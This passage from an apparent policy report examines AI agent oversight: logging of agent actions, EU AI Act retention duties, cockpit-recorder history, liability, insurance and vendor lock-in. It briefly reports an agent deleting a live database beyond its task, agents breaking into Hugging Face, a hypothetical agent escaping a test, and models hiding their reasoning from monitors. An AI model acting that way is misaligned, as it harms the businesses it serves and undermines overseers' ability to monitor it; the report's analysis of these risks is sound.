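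Enterprise use of Cowork may provide an earlier test. Administrators can allow automatic approval without making it the default, and their staff do many kinds of work besides programming. If neither Anthropic nor most administrators make automatic approval the default by the end of 2027, that will show that large organisations can resist the trend.

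## Which records of AI actions will be kept, and will the habit last?

When people stop approving an agent's actions beforehand, its log becomes their main way of finding out what it did. Logging software often leaves out the most useful part by default. A company can change that setting in an afternoon, but the laws on how long to keep logs and who may see them are likely to change much more slowly.

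### What a useful record contains

After an accident like the one at PocketOS, where an agent deleted a live database, investigators would want five things from the log:

| Part of the record | At PocketOS | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The unrelated task the agent was working on | Whether the request was bad or the agent went beyond it |
| Action | The exact command that deleted the database | What happened, and in what order |
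| Tool | Railway's API, which ran deletions immediately | Which route needs a safeguard |
| Identity and permission | The agent, the person it was working for and the broad access token | Who acted, and whether they should have been able to |
| Outcome | The loss of the database | Whether the command worked and what it damaged |

A log without one of these parts can mislead. If a host records only that somebody with a valid token asked for a deletion, the entry looks the same whether a person or an agent sent the request. Companies make this worse when they let several agents share credentials, one of the problems reported in Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 300 security executives. Fewer than half of the executives could say confidently where their agents were, what the agents could reach or what they were allowed to do. Okta sells identity-management software,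 so it has an interest in the problem.

A model's written reasoning is becoming a less dependable record of why an agent acted. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows.

A company that starts logging only after an accident can't find out whether its agent had made smaller versions of the same mistake earlier. It also can't tell whether a new model is safer than the old one, because it has no earlier figures to compare. Other records sometimes fill part of the gap, as they did for PocketOS's bookings, but copies of an agent's instructions are less likely to exist elsewhere.

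### What companies record now

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), an article in the trade publication Help Net Security, reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. 70% said they let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, and only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. If the same people answered both questions, at least 21% had dropped some human approvals without being able to see and audit everything their agents did.

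When asked a looser question about whether they had visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems, 84% of respondents said they did. Many evidently count partial monitoring as visibility. Even the 49% figure may be too high, since it depends on what managers believe about their own logs.

A company also can't check the log of an agent it doesn't know about. The Paypers reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 82% of enterprises had unknown AI agents on their systems. When an agent goes beyond its defined scope, 38% of respondents require human approval, 24% require a log entry and 11% block the action automatically. The share that logs such actions is probably higher than 24%, because a company that blocks an action is likely to record it too.

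The nearest thing to a shared log format comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software records its activity. It calls the record of one step in a longer process a span. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers operations such as creating an agent, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers each model call that returns an answer or a request to use a tool. If suppliers use the same names for these steps, a company can follow one job across several products without translating between their logs.

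OpenTelemetry's AI conventions aren't finished. The project moved them into a separate repository in June 2026 so that they could change at their own pace (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). They were still marked as in development, and the repository had no official release by August 21. Toolmakers can still change the conventions fairly easily, but this will be harder once thousands of products use them.

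The database company Greptime (2026) shows that a Python programmer using OpenAI's models can turn on basic records with one line of code. These records omit the text of prompts and answers unless the programmer enables it separately. Claude Code's export has a similar default and also omits exact commands. Someone reading either log could see that a model was used without knowing what a person had asked it to do.

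There are good reasons for this default. Prompts can contain passwords, patients' details or an employee's private remarks, and a company can't leak text it never stored or be forced to hand it over in a lawsuit. Some customers go further and sign a zero-retention contract, in which the AI supplier agrees not to keep their prompts and outputs after answering. The customer's own log may then be the only full copy. If the customer never switched it on, there may be no central record of why an agent acted.

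### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act will require logging for high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring and some safety components of regulated products. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and the logs must help people spot risks and monitor the system.

The article lists the required log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. Suppliers of other systems have to work out which events are relevant, so two makers of hiring software could keep quite different logs and both argue that they comply.

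Providers, the companies that supply an AI system, must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Deployers, the organisations that use the system, must do the same (European Commission, *Article 26*). The exception refers especially to data protection law, so privacy rules can shorten the period.

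The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties in July 2026. They were due to apply on August 2, 2026 to listed uses such as hiring, and a year later to AI in regulated products. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they now start on December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and on August 2, 2028 for regulated products. Most systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

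An employer could therefore go on using a hiring system it installed in November 2027 for as long as nobody redesigned it, with no duty under the Act to keep its logs. This gives suppliers a reason to leave old designs alone. The exemption may not protect many suppliers for long, because AI products change so often, but that depends on whether regulators treat a new model as a significant change.

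Six months is also short compared with the time available for enforcement. The same regulation gives the EU's AI Office, which supervises systems whose maker also built the underlying model, five years to penalise an infringement. A company that kept logs for the minimum period could delete the evidence four and a half years before that deadline. The AI Office can order a company to retain data, but some of it may be gone by the time the order is made.

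Providers must tell deployers how to collect and interpret the logs and must give authorities access on request, according to datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog. None of the three articles gives a person harmed by the system a right to see the logs. Companies may also struggle to retrieve their own logs. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, finds that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that these cover a particular AI system or that someone knows how to retrieve its logs.

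American states have focused on incident reports and audits for the largest AI developers. California's SB 53 already requires these developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, and from January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will allow only 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

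Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have promised the White House they will hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so they may choose auditors before knowing what the auditors will have to check.

These rules may improve logs indirectly. A developer with 72 hours to describe an incident needs records it can search immediately, and an auditor will ask for evidence. But most organisations that use AI agents don't develop frontier models. Reports also cover only incidents that somebody noticed, whereas a full log lets people look back for ones they missed.

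### Why cockpit recorders took decades to change

Cockpit voice recorders are a useful comparison because, like records of AI actions, they keep evidence for investigators but also record people at work. According to Grossi, US airliners with turbine engines had to carry one by July 1, 1966. A 1964 newspaper report, *Cockpit Voice Recorder To Aid Flight Safety*, describes a model that used a closed loop of magnetic tape and kept only the last 30 minutes of sound, recording over anything older.

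The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, has since lengthened the required recording time twice. The dates below come from the FAA's *Revisions to Cockpit Voice Recorder and Digital Flight Data Recorder Regulations* (2008), a notice from the business aviation association NBAA (2011), and the FAA's final rule (2026).

| | From 30 minutes to 2 hours | From 2 hours to 25 hours |
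|---|---|---|
| Accident investigators recommend it | 1996 for new recorders, 1999 for existing aircraft | 2018 |
| FAA proposes a rule | 2005 | 2023 |
| Final rule | 2008 | 2026 |
| Deadline for existing airliners | 2012 | 2030, set by Congress |

For nearly 46 years, the rules allowed some airliners to keep only the last 30 minutes of cockpit recordings. The second change to the rule will have taken almost 12 years from the investigators' recommendation to the last deadline for airliners.

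Investigators lost evidence in the meantime. In July 2017 an Air Canada jet approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway and flew over aircraft waiting there. Notice reached investigators 46 hours late. The cockpit recorder kept only two hours of sound and had already overwritten the event, so they couldn't hear how the crew had made the mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board listed 14 events between 2003 and 2018 in which recorders had overwritten the sound investigators needed. By January 2024 the board had counted at least 14 more since making its recommendation.

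Technology explains part of the delay in requiring two-hour recordings, since many aircraft still carried tape recorders that had to be removed, but it doesn't explain the delay in requiring 25-hour recordings. Europe adopted the 25-hour requirement in 2015, according to SKYbrary's *Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR)*, and the UN's aviation body followed in 2016, both for large aircraft built from 2021. American regulators did not propose it until 2023.

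A larger obstacle was the cost of changing aircraft already in service. For a new aircraft, a 25-hour recorder costs at most about $5,200 more than a two-hour one. An existing aircraft needs a new unit costing about $25,000, or roughly $582 million for the 23,273 aircraft in the FAA's estimate. The FAA left existing aircraft out of its rule, but Congress set the 2030 deadline for airliners. In 2008 the FAA had also dropped the two-hour retrofit for many private and charter aircraft, largely because of NBAA's objections, according to NBAA.

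The FAA could estimate what the recorders would cost but not how many accidents a longer recording would help prevent, so it described the benefit without giving a dollar figure. A manager deciding whether to keep AI logs for another year faces the same difficulty, because they know what storage will cost but not whether an accident will happen.

Pilots also objected, but this seems to have delayed the changes less. Their main union opposed the two-hour recording because it came without stronger privacy protection. Thirty-seven commenters on the 25-hour proposal raised privacy concerns, including fears that employers would use recordings for discipline and that crews would speak less openly. Flying's *FAA Proposes Extending Cockpit Voice Recording to 25 Hours* reports that major airlines supported the change. The FAA overruled the privacy objections both times.

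Aircraft have to be taken apart to fit longer recorders, but an AI supplier can extend log retention with a software update, so a change that took aviation more than a decade might take weeks. Judging by aviation, though, a legal minimum can become the usual amount. Makers of smaller aircraft kept fitting two-hour recorders where the law allowed it, even though longer ones cost little more. Many AI companies may likewise treat the AI Act's six months as the normal time to keep logs and delete them soon after.

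The rule on how the regulator may use the recordings has lasted longer than any required recording length. The FAA (1964) barred itself from using them to fine pilots or act against their licences, and that ban still applies. In the same period, the required length has grown fiftyfold. The original ban didn't bind the courts, and the FAA still has no control over what an airline does with a recording it gets back. Pilots' unions have complained about these gaps for years without getting them closed.

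The rule may have lasted because it works, not because it is locked in, since crews who trusted the regulator less might speak less freely in the cockpit. But the gaps in the protection have lasted just as long, even though the people being recorded plainly don't want them.

### A secrecy default written into law

After the Second World War, the United States wrote a much stricter access rule into the Atomic Energy Act. The rule made whole categories of nuclear information "born secret", meaning they were classified from the start and officials could release them only after a review. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, traces the rule to the secrecy routines of the wartime bomb project.

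Congress loosened parts of the law in 1954 to encourage private nuclear power, but the secrecy default is still in force. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the default cut off legitimate research and strained relations with Britain, and officials used it to keep information from lawyers defending scientists accused of disloyalty. It also failed to stop the Soviet Union from building its own bombs within a few years.

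A default like this lasts partly because anyone who wants a document released must request a review and succeed, while those who prefer secrecy need not do anything. A rule that made AI logs confidential unless a regulator asked for them would put the same burden on researchers and injured people. But the Cold War helped sustain nuclear secrecy, and logs from most uses of AI have no comparable security justification. The nuclear example is therefore better evidence of how a secrecy default works than of how long one for AI logs would last.

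Secret records can still be released later, as when the government declassifies a nuclear document after fifty years, but an AI log that a company deletes after six months is lost. For serious actions, such as deleting data or moving money, a company could therefore encrypt and store the full text and require two people to approve opening it. This would leave time to decide who should have access, although a hacker might steal the stored text or a court might demand it.

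### Which parts will be hard to change?

Cost should fade sooner than the other obstacles to keeping better records. Text takes little storage and basic logging can take one line of code, so a company that wants better records can usually afford them. Adding logging to older systems that weren't designed for it is expensive, but that expense shrinks as companies replace those systems.

Within a few years, network effects are likely to make the log format hard to change. The names it uses matter less than what it records by default, because a converter can translate between different names for the same event but can't recover an instruction that was never logged. People who want to influence OpenTelemetry's format before its first official release would therefore do better to argue about the defaults than the names.

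A company can change its own retention period at any time, but the EU's six-month minimum will probably last at least a decade after it takes effect. In the 2026 regulation, lawmakers reopened much of the Act and postponed the logging duties but kept the six-month minimum, which gives some support for this forecast. The study of American referendums also found that laws on obscure subjects tend to survive because few people pay attention to them, and record-keeping is such a subject. A serious accident in which the logs had just expired could lead lawmakers to change the minimum much sooner.

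The rules on who may use AI logs, and for what, look hardest to change. Any change takes something from a party that already has it, such as a company's control of its own records or an employee's protection against being watched. Companies and employees also have a reason to resist before an accident happens, since a log that is harmless today may be damaging afterwards. If these rules follow the pattern of the cockpit rule, the first version could last for decades with its gaps intact. The cockpit rule is only one case, but no other part of the recorder rules has stayed the same for so long.

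Companies will almost certainly keep logging times, errors and usage, because they need these records to fix faults and check bills. The habit of leaving prompts out of the logs is less entrenched, since any company can end it alone, but privacy law, fear of lawsuits and default settings all favour it. If OpenTelemetry's first official release still leaves prompts out, and EU regulators haven't asked for them by December 2027, most companies will probably still be unable to say what their agents were told to do.

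## Who pays when AI causes harm, and how long will that division last?

Law, contracts and insurance together determine who pays when an AI agent causes a loss. For now, much of the cost is likely to fall on the business that uses the agent, because suppliers limit what they will pay and insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies. Earlier liability rules suggest that such arrangements can last for decades, even when their makers expected them to be temporary.

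### One mistake, three layers

Suppose a tour company pays $500 a month for an AI agent that manages its bookings. The agent cancels the wrong family's trip, and replacing the flights and hotels at short notice costs the family $20,000.

The family bought the trip from the tour company, so their legal claim would normally be against that company, whether a person or an AI made the mistake.

The tour company then tries to recover its loss from the AI supplier under their contract. If that contract caps damages at 12 months' fees, as Anthropic's standard terms do, the company can recover at most $6,000 and has to pay the other $14,000 itself. It may recover nothing if the supplier never promised that the agent would get bookings right.

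Insurance may pay the rest, but only if the company has a policy that covers customers' financial losses and doesn't exclude AI.

The gap grows quickly when a fault repeats. If the agent had cancelled 50 such trips overnight, the bill would have been $1 million, and the company could still have recovered at most $6,000 from its supplier.

### Can a business blame its AI?

In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a discount for bereaved travellers after his flight. The airline refused to pay and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and held the airline liable, according to Insure Your Agent, a website about AI insurance. Moffatt received about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims and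 its decisions don't bind other courts, but it reached this one without any new law, by applying the ordinary rule that a business must take reasonable care over what it tells customers.

California has now put a similar principle into a statute. Since January 1, 2026, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which Assembly Bill 316 added, has barred a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". A defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was more at fault. The tour company could therefore still blame its supplier, and the statute doesn't settle how the two should divide the damages.

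*Mobley v. Workday* raises the harder question of whether a supplier owes anything to people who never dealt with it. Workday sells software that helps employers screen job applicants. Derek Mobley sued it in 2023, alleging that its AI tools discriminated against applicants who were Black, disabled or over 40. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let much of the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent.

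In May 2025 Lin provisionally let other applicants join the age claim. Workday had objected that the group could include hundreds of millions of people, but she replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In March 2026 she let the age claims proceed but dismissed claims under California's employment law and federal disability law, as MLex's *Workday partly loses bid to dismiss US discrimination claims* (2026) reports.

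More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company says it is a software vendor that made none of the disputed decisions. It also argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined. Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

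Four years after the case began, no court will have decided whether Workday's tools discriminated or whether the company has to pay. Lin's ruling on the groups may largely decide the outcome in practice, since few rejected applicants could afford to sue alone. If Lin lets the groups continue and they win, a liability cap in Workday's contracts with employers won't limit what the applicants can claim, because they never agreed to it.

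### What Europe's new law covers

European law makes software suppliers pay for some kinds of harm even if they were careful. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which revises the EU's Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product and applies to products first supplied after December 8, 2026. An injured person has to show that the software was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this defect caused the damage.

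Proving a defect in an AI system could be very hard for an outsider, so the directive shifts part of the burden. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court must presume a defect or a causal link once the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A court must also presume a defect if the supplier fails to hand over relevant evidence. The supplier can try to rebut either presumption. As long as it controls the software, the supplier also remains responsible for faulty updates and for failing to provide safety updates.

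No contract can take these rights away from the injured person. But the directive protects only people, not companies, and covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property and data that people use professionally. The family with the cancelled trip would get nothing under it, because they lost only money. They might have a claim if an agent had destroyed their photographs or flooded their house. PocketOS would have no claim for its deleted database even if it were European.

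ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer, even if another firm built it. A business that only uses an agent internally is probably treated differently. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts client letters with ChatGPT. The adviser hasn't put a product on the market, but she is still responsible under existing rules for errors in the letters.

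The directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers at Reed Smith, found around September that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken only early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany passed its law in October. Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by December 4, five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky. People generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company, so in late countries they will mostly have to rely on older law for now.

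The national laws will also differ. Suppliers can normally escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence could help AI developers, whose models often behave in ways nobody predicted, but Finland doesn't allow it. Finland and Sweden also plan to drop the word "excessive" from the test for shifting the burden of proof. Lanphear and colleagues doubt that the directive permits this, and expect claimants to look for the country with the most favourable rules.

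The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new AI liability law, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). The centre-right lawmaker Arba Kokalari replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act.

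Part of their disagreement is about unreleased AI. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wants a new law to cover testing and development. Under the product directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service. If an unreleased agent broke out of a test and damaged someone's property, its developer could probably use that defence. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

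### What AI suppliers promise their customers

The European directive stops a supplier from limiting its liability to an injured person, but businesses can still divide many of their losses between themselves by contract. In their standard business terms, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have capped their liability at an amount based on what the customer paid over about a year. Suppliers also commonly provide AI services "as is" and make customers responsible for checking the output. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms, but a small tour company usually has to accept the standard ones.

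Suppliers have been more generous about copyright. Between September and December 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to defend paying business customers against certain copyright claims over AI output. Once one supplier made the offer, its rivals had good reason to match it. Contract terms can therefore change within months when buyers care about a risk and suppliers compete to cover it.

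None of those copyright promises would cover the cancelled trips. Suppliers could also compete to cover agents' mistakes, but this is less likely because the losses depend so heavily on what each customer lets its agent do. A supplier that promised to cover deleted databases would be paying for losses caused partly by customers giving their agents overly broad access tokens. It might offer this cover only to customers who kept certain safeguards switched on.

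Other businesses are also deciding which losses they won't cover. On October 13, 2026, JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear any resulting losses, according to ActuIA. If other banks do the same, people may come to accept this as the normal rule before any court or legislature has considered it.

### Insurers begin to exclude AI

Until recently, most insurance policies didn't mention AI, so they covered AI accidents like any others. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this with the early days of hacking. About twenty years ago, insurers found that their ordinary policies were covering data breaches that nobody had priced, so they excluded those losses and sold separate cyber policies.

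Insurers are now doing the same with AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard forms that most US general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation "arising out of" generative AI. Another removes cover only for harms such as defamation, and another removes it for injury and damage from products and completed work. A lawyer interviewed in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) said that by August insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions.

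Insurers can usually absorb one large claim, but they struggle to price thousands that arrive together, especially with little history to go on. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI camera on a production line, which could pass thousands of defective products before anyone noticed. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said in October that there had been very few AI claims so far (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

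Doyle also warned that broad exclusions would cause confusion. For example, if a shop's employee asks a chatbot how to store a chemical, misreads the answer and starts a fire, it is unclear whether the fire arose out of AI. Courts will have to settle many questions like that, and insurers and customers who have paid for the litigation may then be reluctant to abandon the wording it clarified.

The tour company's general liability policy probably wouldn't have covered the cancelled trip even without an AI exclusion, because such policies mainly cover physical harm. The company would need cover for professional mistakes or one of the new AI policies. Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* offers cover for customers' financial losses from AI errors, and the company raised its limit to $25 million per organisation in January (Armilla, 2026). Armilla also sells its policy alongside cyber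 insurance from Chaucer, with rules agreed in advance on which policy pays when an accident involves both. That should reduce disputes, but a small business may not know it needs a second policy until an insurer refuses its claim.

### A ten-year cap that could last 108 years

The Price-Anderson Act is a warning for anyone who proposes temporarily limiting AI companies' liability. In 1957 private insurers would cover an American nuclear power plant for no more than $60 million, and companies were reluctant to build reactors when an accident could cost far more. Congress added up to $500 million of government money per accident and capped total liability at $560 million. This protection was supposed to last ten years, by which time insurers would have more experience of the industry.

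Congress has extended the Act repeatedly since then, most recently in 2024, and it now runs to the end of 2065, 108 years after it began. Starting in 1975, Congress moved most of the burden from the government to the industry by requiring every reactor owner to contribute after a major accident. Insurance and these contributions now provide about $16 billion, but liability is still capped.

The expiry dates did little to end the nuclear industry's protection. As each one approached, the industry could ask for more time, and reactors already covered stayed covered even when Congress let the law lapse for new ones. Letting it expire would therefore have hurt future builders without helping people near existing reactors.

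The law may have lasted partly on its merits. It guarantees money for victims and makes it easier to claim after a serious accident. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers quickly paid the living expenses of families who had left the area. But nobody can say whether the industry still needs the cap, because no large American reactor has ever operated commercially without it. An AI liability cap could cause the same problem. Once every supplier had built its prices and investment plans around the cap, there would be no unprotected suppliers to compare them with.

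### How airline limits wore away

The Warsaw Convention also protected a young industry, but its limits on liability steadily weakened. Under the 1929 treaty, an airline on an international flight had to compensate injured passengers unless it proved it had taken all necessary precautions. In return, the treaty capped what the airline owed, except in cases of wilful misconduct.

| Year | Change | Limit per passenger |
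|---|---|---|
| 1929 | Countries sign the Warsaw Convention | 125,000 gold francs, later about $8,300 |
| 1955 | A protocol doubles the limit for countries that join it | 250,000 gold francs, or about $16,600 |
| 1966 | Airlines flying to and from the United States accept a higher limit | $75,000 |
| 1992 | Japanese airlines give up the limit | None |
| 2003 | The Montreal Convention takes effect | None, unless the airline proves it wasn't at fault |

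The first large breach appeared after 37 years, and a replacement treaty took effect after 74. Inflation made the fixed limits harsher on passengers every year. At 3% inflation, a cap that never rises loses half its value in about 23 years.

The United States considered even the 1955 limit too low, and in 1965 it announced it would leave the treaty. Airlines didn't want to face unlimited claims in American courts, so they agreed to pay more, and the government stayed. The treaty let airlines choose to exceed its limit, so they could act without waiting for every government to agree. This mattered because another attempt to amend the treaty, in 1971, never took effect.

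A large buyer could put similar pressure on AI suppliers by refusing to sign contracts with low liability caps, and a state could do so by threatening to pass its own law. Price-Anderson faced no comparable pressure because its protection applied nationwide and people living near a reactor had no contract to refuse.

### A clause that lawyers kept copying

Airlines and nuclear companies had good reason to defend their liability caps. Government bonds show that a contract term can survive even when hardly anyone benefits from it.

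Many of these bonds contain a *pari passu* clause, in which the government promises to rank the debt equally with its other debts. Most lawyers didn't think this stopped a government from paying some lenders and not others. But in 2000 the investment fund Elliott Associates persuaded a Brussels court that Peru could not pay its other lenders unless it paid Elliott too, and Peru settled. The ruling meant one lender could disrupt a deal in which all the others had agreed to accept less.

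Mitu Gulati and Robert Scott, in *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction* (2013), studied more than a thousand government debt contracts and interviewed hundreds of people in the business. Lawyers told them that the Brussels ruling was wrong and the clause dangerous, yet most new bonds used much the same wording. Gulati and Scott blame the way large law firms work. Lawyers make money by completing many deals quickly, so they copy the last contract. A firm that spent months improving the clause would bear the whole cost, while its rivals could copy the result for free. Unfamiliar wording might also make investors wonder what was wrong with the bond.

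American courts then adopted a similar reading in a case against Argentina, which helped push the country into default in 2014. Weeks later, the International Capital Market Association, a trade body, published a safer clause. The problem had lasted 14 years since the Brussels ruling, but once there was a wording that everyone could adopt together, many governments soon used it in new bonds. Bonds already on the market kept the old clause.

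AI suppliers' liability caps are hard to change because suppliers benefit from them and lawyers copy them from earlier contracts. Software companies were already basing caps on a year's fees when their products mostly did what users told them to do. That formula makes less sense for an agent that costs $500 a month and can cancel every booking a company has, but a lawyer who starts from last year's contract may not notice the problem.

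### Will the courts adapt in time?

Some people would reply that courts will adapt liability law to AI, as they have always done with new technology. Their best example is the car, where two state courts expanded manufacturers' liability without waiting for a legislature. In the nineteenth century, someone hurt by a defective product could usually sue only the person who had sold it to them. In 1916 New York's highest court let Donald MacPherson sue Buick after a wheel on his car collapsed, although he had bought the car from a dealer. In 1960 New Jersey's highest court refused to enforce a standard disclaimer that American carmakers used to avoid paying for injuries.

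Courts can be fast, too. Moffatt got a ruling on a chatbot's mistake about 15 months after the conversation. The California statute may have changed little if courts would have rejected the excuse anyway.

But 44 years passed between the two car rulings, and judges can decide only the cases that reach them. Few people will sue over a cancelled trip when legal fees would exceed the loss. Suppliers can also settle the cases they expect to lose, which pays those customers but sets no precedent for others. Courts are more willing to override a contract for an injured consumer than for a business that lost money. Steady adaptation is therefore most likely for the injuries that the European directive already covers, and least likely for financial losses between companies.

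The argument for fixing liability rules early is that investors and insurers need to know what they could owe. Nuclear companies argued this in 1957, and they were probably right at the time. But a rule can be clear without being lenient to companies. The European directive also makes suppliers' obligations clear, but it requires them to pay. Because there have been so few AI claims, a legislature has a better basis for deciding who should be responsible than for setting a cap that could last for decades.

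A legislature that wanted to protect AI suppliers for a limited time could avoid some of the problems with Price-Anderson. It could raise the cap automatically with inflation and the size of the industry, and when the protection expired, end it for existing products as well as new ones. It could also leave a few suppliers unprotected from the start, or let some states opt out, to provide evidence of whether anyone still needed the protection.

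### How long each layer is likely to last

The rule that a business can't avoid liability by blaming its AI will probably last indefinitely, mainly because it fits older law and is hard to argue against, with little lock-in involved.

Europe's directive is also likely to last for decades. The rules it replaces date from 1985, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*, and the new text still preserves special national schemes that existed on July 30, 1985. The old rules will still apply to products supplied before December 9, 2026. People generally have ten years to bring a claim, so the old and new rules will both matter until about the end of 2036. A new AI liability law could add to the directive much sooner, but the split in the European Parliament makes that uncertain.

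Insurers can change a policy at each renewal, usually once a year, so the precise exclusions may not last long. The separation between ordinary and AI insurance could last much longer. Separate cyber insurance has survived for about twenty years, partly because insurers have built teams, prices and records of past claims around it. But AI may be harder to keep separate. Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, argues that it will often be impossible to disentangle AI from the other causes of a loss. If nearly every accident eventually involves some AI, an AI exclusion would leave an ordinary policy covering very little, and insurers would have to narrow the exclusion or lose customers.

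Suppliers' liability caps look the most locked in, given how easy they would be to change. A supplier could rewrite its terms at any time, but it has little reason to be the first to accept larger losses, and most customers are too small to insist. Caps based on a year's fees will probably still be normal in 2035. That would be less likely if a major supplier promised to pay well beyond that amount for its agents' mistakes, or if a trade body published a model clause for agents and large buyers adopted it.

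A statutory cap on AI suppliers' liability would be harder to remove than any of these, because suppliers would defend it and the referendum study suggests that most other people would stop following the issue.

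## Which AI vendors and interfaces will be hard to leave?

A business that dislikes its AI supplier's liability cap can look for another supplier, but the difficulty of leaving depends on what it has to replace. Take the tour company whose agent manages bookings. Its system has four layers, which people often lump together as "the vendor":

| Layer | At the tour company | What leaving involves |
|---|---|---|
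| Model | The AI that reads each request and decides what to do | Changing a name in the code and checking the new model's work |
| Protocol | The interface that connects the agent to the booking system | Connecting every tool again in another way |
| Agent platform | The product that runs the agent and holds its permissions and memory | Rebuilding the rules and moving or losing the memory |
| Workflow | Who handles cancellations, and what they check | Retraining and perhaps hiring staff |

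The model is easier to replace than the platform or the workflow. Organizations are likely to become most dependent on a supplier through its platform, while their workflows may outlast several suppliers.

### Models change faster than suppliers

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) tracked usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one interface. The ten leading models in December 2025 had about 60% of usage, and none had existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point that year.

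Much of this turnover was between models from the same supplier, so a customer could keep moving to newer models without changing supplier. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, and use of rival models barely changed.

*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) looks at what developers do when a supplier retires a model they use. Every request to a retired model fails, so they have to replace it. Kim searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for changes that replaced models retired by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Of 2,236 changes that named the replacement, only 8% moved to another supplier. A further 16% kept the first supplier and added a second.

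The amount of code involved was usually small, though it grew quickly for more elaborate applications:

| Type of application | Files changed (median) | Lines added (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Only sends prompts to a model | 2 | 6 |
| Uses an agent or tools | 5 | 63 |
| Searches a store of documents | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a model trained further on its own data | 14 | 693 |

Changing six lines of code is too little work to explain why so many developers stayed with their supplier. Many were probably satisfied, since the supplier usually offered a newer model as the obvious successor. The work of testing a rival's model may also have put them off switching. Only 4.5% of the changes mentioned a set of tests for checking results, and without one a developer can't easily tell whether a rival's model would do the job as well. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* gives the same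 possible explanation for why older models keep users even on OpenRouter, where swapping is easy.

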